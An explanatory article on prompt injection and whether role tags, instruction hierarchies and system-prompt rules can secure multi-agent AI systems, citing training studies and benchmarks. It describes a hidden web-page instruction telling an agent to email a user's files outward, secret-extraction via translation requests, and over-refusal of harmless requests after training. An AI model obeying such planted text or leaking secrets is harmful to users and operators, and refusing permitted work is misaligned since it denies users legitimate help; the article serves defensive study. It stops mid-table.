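# Can role tags and system prompts serve as security boundaries in multi-agent AI systems?

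## What are role tags and system prompts, and what would make them a security boundary?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Role tags are markers that software inserts into the input to identify the source of the text that follows. The source may be the operator (the business or developer that deploys the model), the user, a web page, or the model's own earlier output. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, which the software puts at the start of the input. Developers usually use role tags and the system prompt together to tell a model whose instructions to follow.

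Role tags and system prompts became a security matter once models began to read email, browse the web and send messages on people's behalf. Much of what such a model reads comes from strangers, some of whom write text hoping the model will act on it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) calls role tags "the foundation of LLM security". Whether they can serve as a security boundary depends on how they work and on what such a boundary requires. Roughly, a security boundary is a control that every request must pass, that an attacker cannot alter, and whose behaviour people can check.

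### One stream of tokens

A chat window shows separate turns, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are units of text about the size of a word or part of a word. That sequence holds the system prompt, everything the user has typed, every document the application has fetched and the model's own replies. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has no other information. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) points out that if a turn is deleted from the sequence, the model has no record that the exchange took place. People can tell their own thoughts from someone else's speech because the two arrive by different routes, but a model receives its own earlier output and everyone else's text in the same sequence.

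Tags impose some structure on this. They began around 2020, when people using GPT-3, an early OpenAI model that continued whatever text it received, got better answers by laying out their question like a script, with a speaker's name before each line. In 2022, ChatGPT turned those typed names into markers that software inserted and users could not edit. Developers later added a role for tool results, and then one for the model's reasoning. According to Ye and colleagues, each addition solved an immediate engineering problem, and nobody planned the set as a whole.

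A model's harness is the ordinary software around it, which builds the input, runs the model's tool calls and records where every message came from. The harness turns a list of messages into tokens by following a chat template, a fixed set of formatting rules. Harmony, the template OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models, uses seven special tokens. These are reserved symbols, each with its own number in the model's vocabulary, that only the harness can insert. One opens a message, another separates the header (which names the role) from the content, and another closes the message. The role name after the opening token is typically an ordinary token, the same one used for the word "user" in a letter.

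The protection comes from how the harness converts typed text into tokens. If someone types the characters of the opening marker, a properly built harness splits them into several ordinary tokens, so the model receives a different input than it would from the real marker, even though the two look identical on a screen.

### The authority each role should carry

The ranking of roles is called the instruction hierarchy. When instructions conflict, those from more trusted roles take precedence over those from less trusted roles. OpenAI (2025) describes its version in the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave.

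| Role | Whose words follow the tag | Intended authority |
|---|---|---|
| System | OpenAI | Overrides developer and user |
| Developer | The operator | Prevails unless it conflicts with system rules |
| User | The end user | Prevails unless it conflicts with either of the above |
| Assistant, including reasoning | The model | None by default |
| Tool | A program, such as a browser | None by default; its content counts as information |

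Root rules rank above all of these. They come only from the Model Spec, and no message can override them. The role names can mislead because OpenAI reserves the system role for itself. In OpenAI's format, what most people call the system prompt is sent as a developer message.

Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act. The harmony format puts this reasoning in a separate channel under the assistant role, and it formally has no authority. But the model is meant to base its later output on the reasoning's conclusions, and Ye and colleagues describe the reasoning tag as a signal to trust what follows. An attacker therefore has good reason to imitate it.

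The rule for tool output is also less strict than the table suggests, because the tool tag sets a default that the model can depart from using its judgment. A programmer who asks a coding assistant to add a feature expects it to follow the project's own instruction files, which arrive as tool output. The Model Spec therefore lets users delegate authority, even implicitly, and asks the model to use "context, common sense, and careful judgment". The model should ignore instructions unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask about any that might be intended but could cause serious side effects.

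*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, describes a similar arrangement in different terms. It gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to operators, then to users, though this "is not a strict hierarchy". Documents, search results and tool results are "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. If text in a user's turn is presented as coming from the operator, Claude should give it only a user's level of trust, but can be less wary if the text asks for more caution.

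Both documents describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI says its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". OpenAI revised the Model Spec in August 2026, but the main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern teenagers, unsupported premises and clarity about capabilities, and do not affect the ranking of roles.

### Agents, and an example with three of them

An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, which is text in a set format that names a program and supplies its inputs. The harness then stops the model, runs the program, appends the result to the stream under the tool role and starts the model again on the longer input. The model only produces text, and ordinary code controls how that text affects the mailbox or the file system.

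In a multi-agent system, an orchestrator divides a task among other agents, called sub-agents, and combines their results. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, the documentation for an API feature, describes one such design. A root agent creates sub-agents, which can create their own, and each agent keeps a separate context. When a sub-agent finishes, its final answer goes directly to its parent as a block of text containing the message type, task, sender and payload.

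None of harmony's five roles is meant for messages from another agent, so a template like it must put those messages under a role meant for something else. Usually, the orchestrator's task reaches the sub-agent as a user message or as part of its system prompt, and the sub-agent's result comes back as a tool result. Anthropic assigns authority the same way. An orchestrating Claude acts as operator or user for its sub-agents, and what they return counts as conversational input. Roles can be used more loosely in practice, and the Model Spec describes the user role as partly "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model".

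For example, a small office system might have an orchestrator, a web-reading agent and a mail agent. Only the mail agent can open the user's files and send email. The user asks the system to send a colleague a summary of a conference venue's terms. The orchestrator sends the web-reading agent to the venue's site, where one page contains an instruction, invisible in a browser, for any AI that reads it to send the user's files to an outside address.

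The harness puts the page into the web-reading agent's stream under the tool tag, where it has no authority. Suppose the agent still copies the request into its report, as though it were one of the venue's terms. The report reaches the orchestrator as a tool result, again without authority. Suppose the orchestrator then includes the request in the task it writes for the mail agent. The mail agent now receives the request under a user tag, from the one party it should obey. Each tag correctly identified the immediate sender, but none recorded that the request came from a stranger's web page.

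OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* offers useful terms for this. An attacker needs a source, which is some way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Here the web page is the source and the power to email files is the sink. No agent in the example has both, and the messages between them supply the connection. (In OpenAI's multi-agent feature every agent in the tree has access to the same tools, so there a web-reading agent could have both on its own.)

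### Prompt injection

The request on that page is a prompt injection, which is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an authorised instruction. The name comes from the programmer Simon Willison's blog post *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). The day before the post, Riley Goodside had shown that when GPT-3 was asked to translate a sentence ordering it to ignore the task and print something else, it followed the order. The security company Preamble had found the flaw earlier and, by its own account in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*, reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022.

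Willison named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A careless website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, and the visitor includes text that the database then runs. Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) noted that many exploits depend on getting data "incorrectly treated as instruction". Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never parses the text as a command. Four days after naming prompt injection, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". A model has no separate input for text that it should read but never follow as instructions. Special tokens are an attempt to mark off such text within the model's single input stream.

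Goodside's example is a direct injection, in which the attacker types into the application. In an indirect injection, the text arrives through a tool or a document, so the attacker needs no access to the application. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced this form and showed that it worked on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on code-completion engines. When a user had Bing's sidebar open in the Edge browser, hidden text on the current page could influence the model. The paper also covers delivery by email, through code repositories, and through snippets that people copy from a website and paste into a chat.

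A direct injection is mostly a user's attack on the operator, while an indirect injection is an outsider's attack on the user, carried out by the user's own agent. Greshake and colleagues compare processing untrusted retrieved text to executing arbitrary code. They also foresaw worms that spread when an email assistant reads an injected message and sends copies to other people's assistants.

### What security engineers ask of a boundary

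The classic standard comes from James Anderson's 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, which described the reference monitor, the part of a computer system that checks each attempt by a program to access data. Anderson required that the monitor run on every access, that no one be able to tamper with it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave related advice in a 1975 list of design principles, which included complete mediation (checking every access to every object) and economy of mechanism (keeping the protective part simple enough to inspect).

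File permissions are an example of a security boundary. When a program tries to open a file, the operating system checks whether it has permission. The program cannot bypass or change this check, and rewording the request doesn't change the result.

The harness's part of the role-tag scheme can meet this standard, because the code that writes the tags is short, runs on every message and is out of the attacker's reach. But a tag only labels text. The model's computation determines whether it obeys that text, and the attacker's words are part of the input to that computation. Nor can anyone read the model's billions of weights and confirm how it will treat a sentence it has not processed before.

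Permissions alone would not protect the office system either, because of a problem Norm Hardy described in 1988 as "the confused deputy". The deputy in his example was a compiler, a program that translates source code. It had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics, but that directory also held the billing records. A user who had no right to touch those records gave their file name as the place to put some debugging output, and the compiler overwrote them. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission, and it could not tell on whose authority the compiler was acting. Hardy's remedy was to have the caller pass the right to a file along with its name, so that the deputy could not accidentally use its own permissions on the caller's behalf.

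The mail agent is a deputy of this kind. It has permission to send email and the web page does not, but when the agent sends an email on the page's instructions, the mail server receives a valid login.

### A genuine tag and an obedient model

It is easy to confuse the claim that an attacker cannot forge a role tag with the claim that the model acts on the tag. The first is about the harness and the second is about the model, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

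Role tags can be made resistant to forgery, with care. If a harness pastes a web page into the template before converting the whole text to tokens, a role marker typed in the page can become a real one. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) liken this kind of template flaw to SQL injection in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*. Modern templates prevent it with special tokens. But even a genuine tag records only the role that the software declared. Developers who use OpenAI's interface can submit "assistant" messages that no model wrote, and a user who pastes in an article puts its author's words under the user tag. In one example from the Model Spec, a user pastes productivity tips that end with a request to search the mailbox and forward the results. The user tag is authentic and accurate, but it doesn't help the model determine whether the user wants this done. Under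 the Model Spec, the model should notice that the request is odd and ask the user about it.

Edelman and colleagues point out that a transformer (the standard design for language models) with just two layers could identify a passage's role by looking back to the latest special token and reading the role name after it. But training doesn't force a model to learn this rule. In ordinary conversations, the style and position of a passage also show who wrote it, so a model that relied on those cues would do just as well on its training data. Both Edelman and colleagues and Ye and colleagues found that current models do rely on them.

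### Why a low failure rate is not a boundary

Suppose training gets a model to ignore planted requests 99 times in 100. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1% and 100 attempts, that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt and reaches 95% at about the 300th. If better training cuts *p* tenfold to 0.1%, the attacker still reaches 63% after 1,000 attempts. Making that many attempts takes little effort, since one web page can reach thousands of agents and one mailing list can reach more.

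The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is an idealisation. Text that fails once may fail again when resent to the same model, so an attacker who repeats it may succeed less often than the formula predicts. An attacker who studies each failure and rewrites the text should succeed more often.

Other security controls also rely on probability. An attacker has about a 1 in 3 × 10³⁸ chance of guessing a 128-bit encryption key on each try, and can't improve those odds by choosing guesses cleverly. A model's failure rate is dozens of orders of magnitude higher, and it depends on the wording of the input, which the attacker chooses.

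Measured rates have been well above 1%. Ye and colleagues cite a May 2026 paper in which Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, both since superseded, failed 11% and 25% of the time against a set of automated attacks. At those rates, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds would be 69% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 94% for GPT-5.4. This is only illustrative, because the published figures average over different attacks, some of which may never work on a given model. Ye and colleagues expect human attackers who adapt as they go to do better than the automated attacks did.

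## How are models trained to rank instructions by role, and how much does it help?

Models act on the role labels that a harness adds to text only if they are trained to. Developers therefore fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further, on conversations in which instructions from different roles conflict. This training favours answers that follow the more trusted role.

Supporters of training models to rank instructions by role argue that it addresses several problems at once, such as users talking a chatbot out of its rules, users extracting secrets from its system prompt, and web pages redirecting an agent. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) traces such failures to one root cause, the model following the wrong instruction. Training also leaves the model room to judge which lower-role instructions to follow. A model that never obeyed a lower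 role would be safe from injection but useless for most of what people ask.

### The first instruction hierarchy

OpenAI researchers Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) first proposed the instruction hierarchy in a paper of the same name. They argued that models often gave a developer's system prompt the same priority as text from strangers, and compared this to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, with full control of the machine.

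The researchers wanted models to follow lower-priority instructions that fit the higher-priority ones and ignore the rest. For example, a developer's car-sales chatbot should reply in Spanish if a customer asks it to, but ignore an order to sell a car for a dollar. For instructions that fit, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed them in different roles. They then trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For instructions that don't fit, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen them. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as one that doesn't fit, which is stricter than OpenAI's current Model Spec.

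Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of the instruction hierarchy and compared it with a copy that had the same training without those examples. Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack that they had deliberately left out of training, such as jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. However, the model started to refuse some harmless requests that looked like attacks. The researchers also warned that their models were "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks".

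### The ranking as a formal rule

A later OpenAI paper gives the policy an exact form. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, start from B₀, the set of all possible responses. They then go through the roles from most to least trusted (system, developer, user, tool). If Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role *i*, then:

- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response is in both sets
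- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

Each role can narrow the choice that the roles above it have left, but if its instructions would leave nothing, the model skips them.

OpenAI illustrates this with a maths tutor. The developer tells the model to help without giving away the answer, but the user asks it to solve x² + 2x + 1 = 0 and give only the answer. If the system message contains nothing relevant, it leaves every response allowed. The developer's instruction then narrows these to helpful responses that don't state that x = −1, while the user's instruction requires stating it. No response can satisfy both, so the model skips the user's instruction. It might instead factor the left side and ask which value of x makes it zero. If the user had asked for help in French, the model could have followed both instructions, so it would have had to give its hint in French.

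The rule covers only conflicts, and a planted instruction need not conflict with anything. Suppose the tutor looks something up, and the page it reads contains an instruction to recommend some website. The tutor can recommend the website and still withhold the answer, so the rule, read literally, would not reject the page's instruction. Nor would it reject the instruction to email the user's files in the office example, unless a higher role has forbidden that. The 2024 paper addresses this by rejecting unrelated instructions as well as contradictory ones, and the Model Spec by giving tool output no authority by default. A model needs one of these principles in addition to the ranking.

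The rule works for any number of roles, but training has covered only a few. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that developers fix the role labels during training, so models learn fewer than five levels of privilege, and it is unclear whether they can generalise to more. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes five levels, so a model must rank ten pairs of levels correctly; *k* levels give *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs. The office system has six sources of text (the operator, the user, three agents and the web page).

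### How IH-Challenge trains a model

IH-Challenge is a set of training tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model's answers are scored and the model becomes more likely to give answers like those that scored well. OpenAI describes three ways this can go wrong when the tasks involve role conflicts. A model may fail because an instruction is difficult, even though it ranked the roles correctly. If a second model scores the answers, its mistakes become part of the training. A model can also earn high scores through a shortcut, such as refusing whenever a password comes up.

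Guo and colleagues designed the tasks to avoid all three. The instructions are easy to follow, such as including the word "kiwi", writing only valid JSON (a standard data format) or never revealing a PIN. A short Python program scores every answer. The tasks vary so no single shortcut works on all of them. Some combine two to six rules, and others require the model to find a city's name in a message and print it in a fixed format. One group consists of harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the developer has said is not confidential, and refusing these counts as a failure.

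The training then goes as follows:

1. A language model writes a task, made up of a high-priority instruction, an empty slot for a lower-priority message and a scoring program. The researchers test each program on sample answers that should pass or fail, and then review the tasks by hand.
2. An attacker model, which has no safety guardrails, proposes a message for the slot.
3. A tool inserts the message, runs the conversation on the current version of the model being trained and reports the score to the attacker. The attacker revises its message and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
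4. The attacker's final message goes into the slot. The model being trained answers several times, the program scores each answer, and the training reinforces those that kept to the high-priority instruction.

The attacker never learns, but its attacks become harder over time because it searches for weaknesses in a model that keeps improving. It can write only in the low-priority slot, so it can't change what counts as a correct answer.

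### What improved and what it cost

Guo and colleagues applied this training to GPT-5-Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness over 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness to human attackers who revise their attempts | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Unsafe behaviour, with a safety policy in the system prompt | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Robustness to OpenAI's fixed set of agent injections | 44% | 100% |
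| Robustness on CyberSecEval 2, a public security benchmark | 88% | 91% |
| Correct handling of system–developer conflicts | 86% | 86% |
| Chat win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The best evidence for the method is that the training carried over to attacks unlike the training tasks. The model was trained on tasks involving banned words and PINs, yet it went from resisting fewer than half of the injections in OpenAI's agent test to resisting all of them, including some that tried to make an agent send malicious emails. But the test used a fixed list of injections, written before anyone could study the trained model. When Guo and colleagues later trained an attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate rose steadily.

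In a more demanding test, Guo and colleagues recruited 127 people to attack the models and offered a bounty, usually $510, to be shared among those who succeeded against a given model on a given type of task. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, despite making more attempts per task against the trained model (an average of 52, compared with 33). Only 0.4% of individual attempts on the trained model worked. If attempts were independent, 52 of them at that rate would succeed on about 19% of tasks, which is higher than the 11.7% observed.

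Training did not help with conflicts between the system and developer roles. Its side effects were modest. Scores on science and maths questions barely changed, but the model's chat answers became less likely to beat o1's, and its style matched users' preferences less well. OpenAI's summary lists both declines in a table headed "No capability regressions", although Guo and colleagues use the chat win rate to measure how well the model follows instructions.

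Guo and colleagues also trained a version without the harmless tasks that look forbidden. Its average robustness was higher, at 95.7%, but it refused too much, which the robustness score does not measure. Its helpfulness in safety-sensitive conversations was 61.3%, compared with 77.3% for the full version.

### Training on pairs of answers

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at UC Berkeley and Meta, presents a different method for models whose weights are public. It uses markers to separate the system designer's instruction from a block of data. The model should carry out the instruction and never obey anything in the data.

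Each training example has an input, a good answer and a bad answer. For example, the instruction in the input might ask for a Python function, and the data might describe what the function should do. Chen and colleagues add an unrelated instruction to the end of the data, such as a question about whether dinosaurs exist. The good answer is the function, and the bad answer responds to the dinosaur question. Both the added instruction and the bad answer come from another example in a public dataset, so a program can build the whole training set without human labelling.

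The bad answer is there because of a weakness in an earlier method, StruQ, which trained models only to produce the good one. That approach works for a classifier with few possible outputs, since raising the probability of one output lowers the others. A language model can produce an astronomical number of different texts, so making the good answer more likely may hardly affect the bad one. SecAlign therefore minimises this loss, taken from a standard technique called direct preference optimisation:

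L = −log σ( β log [π(g|x) / π₀(g|x)] − β log [π(b|x) / π₀(b|x)] )

Here *x* is the input, *g* the good answer and *b* the bad one. π(g|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to *g*, and π₀(g|x) is the probability assigned by a frozen copy made before this training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, set to 0.1. The loss falls as the good answer gains probability relative to the bad one, compared with the frozen copy. In one test, the average log probability of the bad answer was about −140 after StruQ and about −300 after SecAlign.

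Chen and colleagues tested this on Meta's small Llama 3 8B Instruct model, using attacks that an algorithm optimised against each version. They gave the attacker a simple goal, counting an attack as successful if the reply began with a particular word. The strongest attack succeeded 97% of the time on the original model, 45% after StruQ and 8% after SecAlign. Simpler handwritten attacks never worked on the SecAlign version, and its general usefulness did not fall. Later attacks optimised against the trained models got past both StruQ and a larger successor to SecAlign, according to the review of earlier work in *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026).

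SecAlign's policy is simpler than OpenAI's. It suits a program that summarises documents, where nothing in a document should count as an instruction, but is a poor fit for a coding assistant that is supposed to follow the instruction files in a project.

### Do models learn roles, or only what usually goes with them?

A model can score well on all these tests without paying attention to role tags. Test designers almost always put the attack in the less trusted role, so a model that has learned to recognise attacks will do as well as one that has learned to recognise roles. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested for this difference in *The Illusion of Role Separation*. They wrote system prompts that told a model to refuse certain requests, then added an order to ignore that restriction. They put the order in the user's message in one version and in the system prompt, where it carried the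 developer's authority, in the other.

An ordinary GPT-3.5 model refused 100% of the time in the first case and 74% in the second, so the source of the order made some difference. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on data built along the lines of the 2024 hierarchy paper. It now refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time. By the usual measure the trained model was very secure, but it had become almost indifferent to who gave the order. (The test used only 50 prompts, and a system prompt that contradicts itself has no obviously correct reading.)

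Wang and colleagues next trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 examples without attacks, so that it could not learn what attacks look like, but it learned other shortcuts. When they swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's answers stayed largely the same, which suggests that it was using the type of task to determine which text to obey. After they added swapped examples to the training data, the model's resistance to one set of attempts to extract its system prompt rose from 33% to 96%.

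The improved model gave special weight to whatever came at the start of the input. When a few general remarks came before the main instruction, its success rate against one type of attack fell from 100% to below 50%. Inserting blank tokens had a similar effect, as did changing only the numbers that encode each token's position. Distance from the start was therefore the likely cause. More training data reduced this problem too, but Wang and colleagues expect that fixing shortcuts one at a time would never end. They prefer to strengthen the signal that separates the roles by leaving a gap in the position numbers between system and user text.

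Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* that StruQ and SecAlign also teach models shortcuts. They put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and counted how often a model refused each. On general-knowledge questions, the original Llama 3 refused 0.5% of first questions and 4% of second ones. After StruQ the figures were 6% and 90%, and after SecAlign 3.5% and 34%. A plausible explanation is that the injected instruction always comes at the end of the data in SecAlign's training examples, so a model can do well by distrusting whatever comes last.

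Li and colleagues' other findings are less convincing. Words common in attacks made the SecAlign version of Llama 3 refuse 16% of harmless prompts, but the SecAlign version of Mistral, another small model, refused none. The largest effects were in separate filtering programs. Li and colleagues also report that the trained models do worse on unfamiliar topics, but most of the averages they give for this match those from the two-question test, so it is hardly separate evidence.

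These studies used small or old models, and newer ones may learn roles better. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared eight models on conflicts over formatting and style. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and in others the role made no difference. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, the system prompt had more influence on larger models.

### Training against an attacker that also learns

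The attacker in IH-Challenge never improved, and Guo and colleagues asked what would happen if both sides trained at once. Four months later, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried this in *GPT-Red*, training an attacking model alongside a group of defending models. The attacker could change one tool result or a few unimportant files, and it earned a reward when its attack succeeded. The defender earned a reward for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. The researchers used many defenders because an attacker that faced only one tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks. The run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model, making it the largest published safety training run.

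OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, released in mid-2026. How much this helped depends on the test. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports a failure rate of 0.05% on GPT-Red's direct injections and says that ordinary capabilities did not suffer. Attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning succeeded over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, but under 10% of the time against GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues also kept the strongest attacks and some entire categories of task, including coding agents, out of the training to see how well it generalised. On these, GPT-5.6's success rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%, though scoring errors and ambiguous cases account for some of the shortfall. The lowest failure rate was on attacks by GPT-Red, the same model that supplied the training data. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

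Hashmi and colleagues tried a similar approach at a much smaller scale. They trained a web agent with 4 billion parameters in a simulated web, where one model invented tasks and another planted instructions in the pages. Training raised the agent's completion rate from 75% to 81% without attacks, and from 23% to 31% when the attacks were written by Kimi K3, a much stronger model not used in the training. The attacks lowered the completion rate by about 52 percentage points before training and 51 after, so much of the gain under attack may come from greater skill at the tasks. The study counted only completed tasks, so it doesn't show how often the agent did what the attacker wanted.

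In the most recent figures, which OpenAI reported on 7 October 2026, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). An agent that reads web pages and email mostly faces indirect injections, which the model failed to resist in about one of every 35 cases.

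## Do rules written in the system prompt hold under attack?

Most operators can't retrain the models they use, but they can write a system prompt. They use it for three purposes: keeping a secret, restricting what the model does, and specifying who may authorise an action. For example, the system prompt of the mail agent in the office example might contain the password to the mail server, an instruction to discuss only office business, and a rule that the agent may send files only when the user asks.

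A single failure does more harm in some of these jobs than in others. If the agent strays off topic once, the user gets one odd reply, but an attacker who gets the password once can use the mail server until someone changes the password. A failure rate that is tolerable for a rule about topics may therefore be too high for a rule that protects a secret.

### Keeping a secret

The broadest test of whether models keep system-prompt secrets is Nevan, a project that Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) ran on 363 models and describe in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*. Similar studies had covered ten models at most. The researchers took the text models listed by OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many companies, and gave each one a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and orders never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1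 Flash then tried to extract the code by sending user messages, while a researcher steered it. A leak counted only if the exact code appeared in a reply.

The agent got the code from 296 models and failed with 50. The other 17 could not be tested, so 86% of the models that could be tested leaked. Few of the leaks took much effort. The agent mostly asked models to transform their instructions, for instance by translating or rewording them, and the code came through unchanged. A single request for a French translation worked on 116 models, although the system prompt specifically ruled out translation. (The agent moved on once a model leaked, so these counts don't show which technique works best.)

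Most of the models that held were recent ones from large developers, and about half were OpenAI's. Every OpenAI model tested from GPT-5.5 onwards held. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash also held, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash leaked. Age doesn't fully explain the results, because the original GPT-5 held while GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 leaked. Training on role conflicts may account for some of the difference. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues could not examine how the models were trained, and they say their audit does not identify the cause.

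The models that held did so under some pressure. Late in the project, the researcher steered the attacking agent through about 2,700 more conversations, which produced only one more leak. But the study used a single attacker, running on a model that leaked its own code in the same test. The exact-match rule also misses partial leaks, so Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro counts as having held even though its replies might let an attacker check guesses at the code. However, models might guard a patient's records more carefully than a meaningless string, which the study did not test.

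A model can also reveal a secret by accident. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, set up a coding assistant whose input included a previous user's password. The attacker, another language model, had up to 15 attempts and could learn from each reply, while the assistant had no memory of earlier attempts. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker, the assistant leaked the password in 38 of 60 trials when it ran on Claude Opus 4.6, 14 of 60 on GPT-5.4 and 12 of 60 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one trial, the assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give the password, then later printed it while explaining how to format a database connection. Newer models have since replaced all three.

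### Restricting behaviour

Even without an attacker, models in early tests often broke behavioural rules in the system prompt. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024 with pairs of contradictory instructions, such as writing at least ten sentences and writing fewer than five, putting one in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. The models followed a single instruction 75% to 91% of the time when nothing conflicted with it. When the two instructions conflicted, they followed the system prompt only 10% to 46% of the time, depending on the model.

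Stronger wording helped somewhat. Telling GPT-4o that it must always follow the system prompt's instruction raised its score on simple prompts from 47% to 64%. Labelling the two instructions and stating which took priority often helped more. But this guidance worked at least as well in the user's message as in the system prompt, so the models responded more to the text's content than to the role it came from.

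*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on nine tasks, including conflicts with tool output. GPT-4o's average score fell from 91.9% on the plain tasks to 70.0% when a less trusted role gave a conflicting instruction. The best open model scored 48% under such conflicts. Stating the order of priority in the system prompt did not clearly improve the results. The models were also more likely to follow whichever instruction was worded more strictly, which an attacker could exploit.

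Newer models do much better. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations and found that system rules prevailed over conflicting user requests 84.6% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 scored 98.3%, while Qwen 3 235B, an open Chinese model, scored 60.4%. Training can raise such scores. OpenAI reports that training with IH-Challenge raised GPT-5-Mini's score from 84% to 95% on its own test of conflicts between system and user.

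Compliance also depends on the kind of rule. Models followed rules about topics and opinions 93.8% of the time and a ban on one particular tool 89.5% of the time, but they followed a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time. An operator who wants no tool calls can block them in the harness instead of relying on the model to follow the rule.

Careful wording still improves compliance. When McCauley and colleagues added clauses telling the model to ignore attempts to override a rule, average compliance on a matched set of direct requests rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. However, the benchmark uses fixed requests, whereas an attacker can keep trying new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 96% of the benchmark's system rules about disclosing information, yet it leaked its code in Nevan. The two tests differ in other ways, but an attack in Nevan had to succeed only once per model, while the benchmark averages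 over many requests.

### Deciding who may authorise an action

A rule about authority requires the model to distinguish a real instruction from someone's claim to have given one. In one of Jain and colleagues' scenarios, a model reads a scientific paper's reviews and the author's reply, then decides whether to accept the paper. The attacker writes the reply and can include a forged notice that a reviewer has raised a score. In 60 trials against the same attacker, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the paper 47 times, GPT-5.4 once and Claude Opus 4.6 never.

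Jain and colleagues then added a paragraph to the prompt about where text comes from, instructing the model to trust the main part of its input over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. In the two scenarios that relied on forged authority, successes fell from 23 in 90 trials to none. In the password scenario, they stayed at 18 in 45. The paragraph gave the models a way to reject a forged notice, but it didn't address the risk that a model might print a password while being helpful.

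The result for forged authority is impressive, but no successes in 90 trials is still compatible with a true success rate of about 3%. The model also has no way to check who wrote the notice, so the paragraph relies on a rule of thumb about position and contradiction. The model might therefore reject a genuine correction, which also arrives late and contradicts what came before, and it might accept a forged notice that avoids contradicting anything.

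The mail agent has a more basic problem, which is that it could follow its system prompt perfectly and still send the files. Its rule is to send files only when the user asks, but the web page's request reaches it under a user tag. No wording in the prompt can recover the request's origin if the harness hasn't passed it on.

### Warning the model about injections

Many operators use the system prompt to warn models that outside text may contain malicious instructions. McCauley and colleagues measured how often models ignored instructions planted in tool output when the system prompt contained no warning, a brief one or a detailed one.

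| Model | No warning | Brief warning | Detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.7% | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| GLM 5 | 61.4% | 70.9% | 83.4% |
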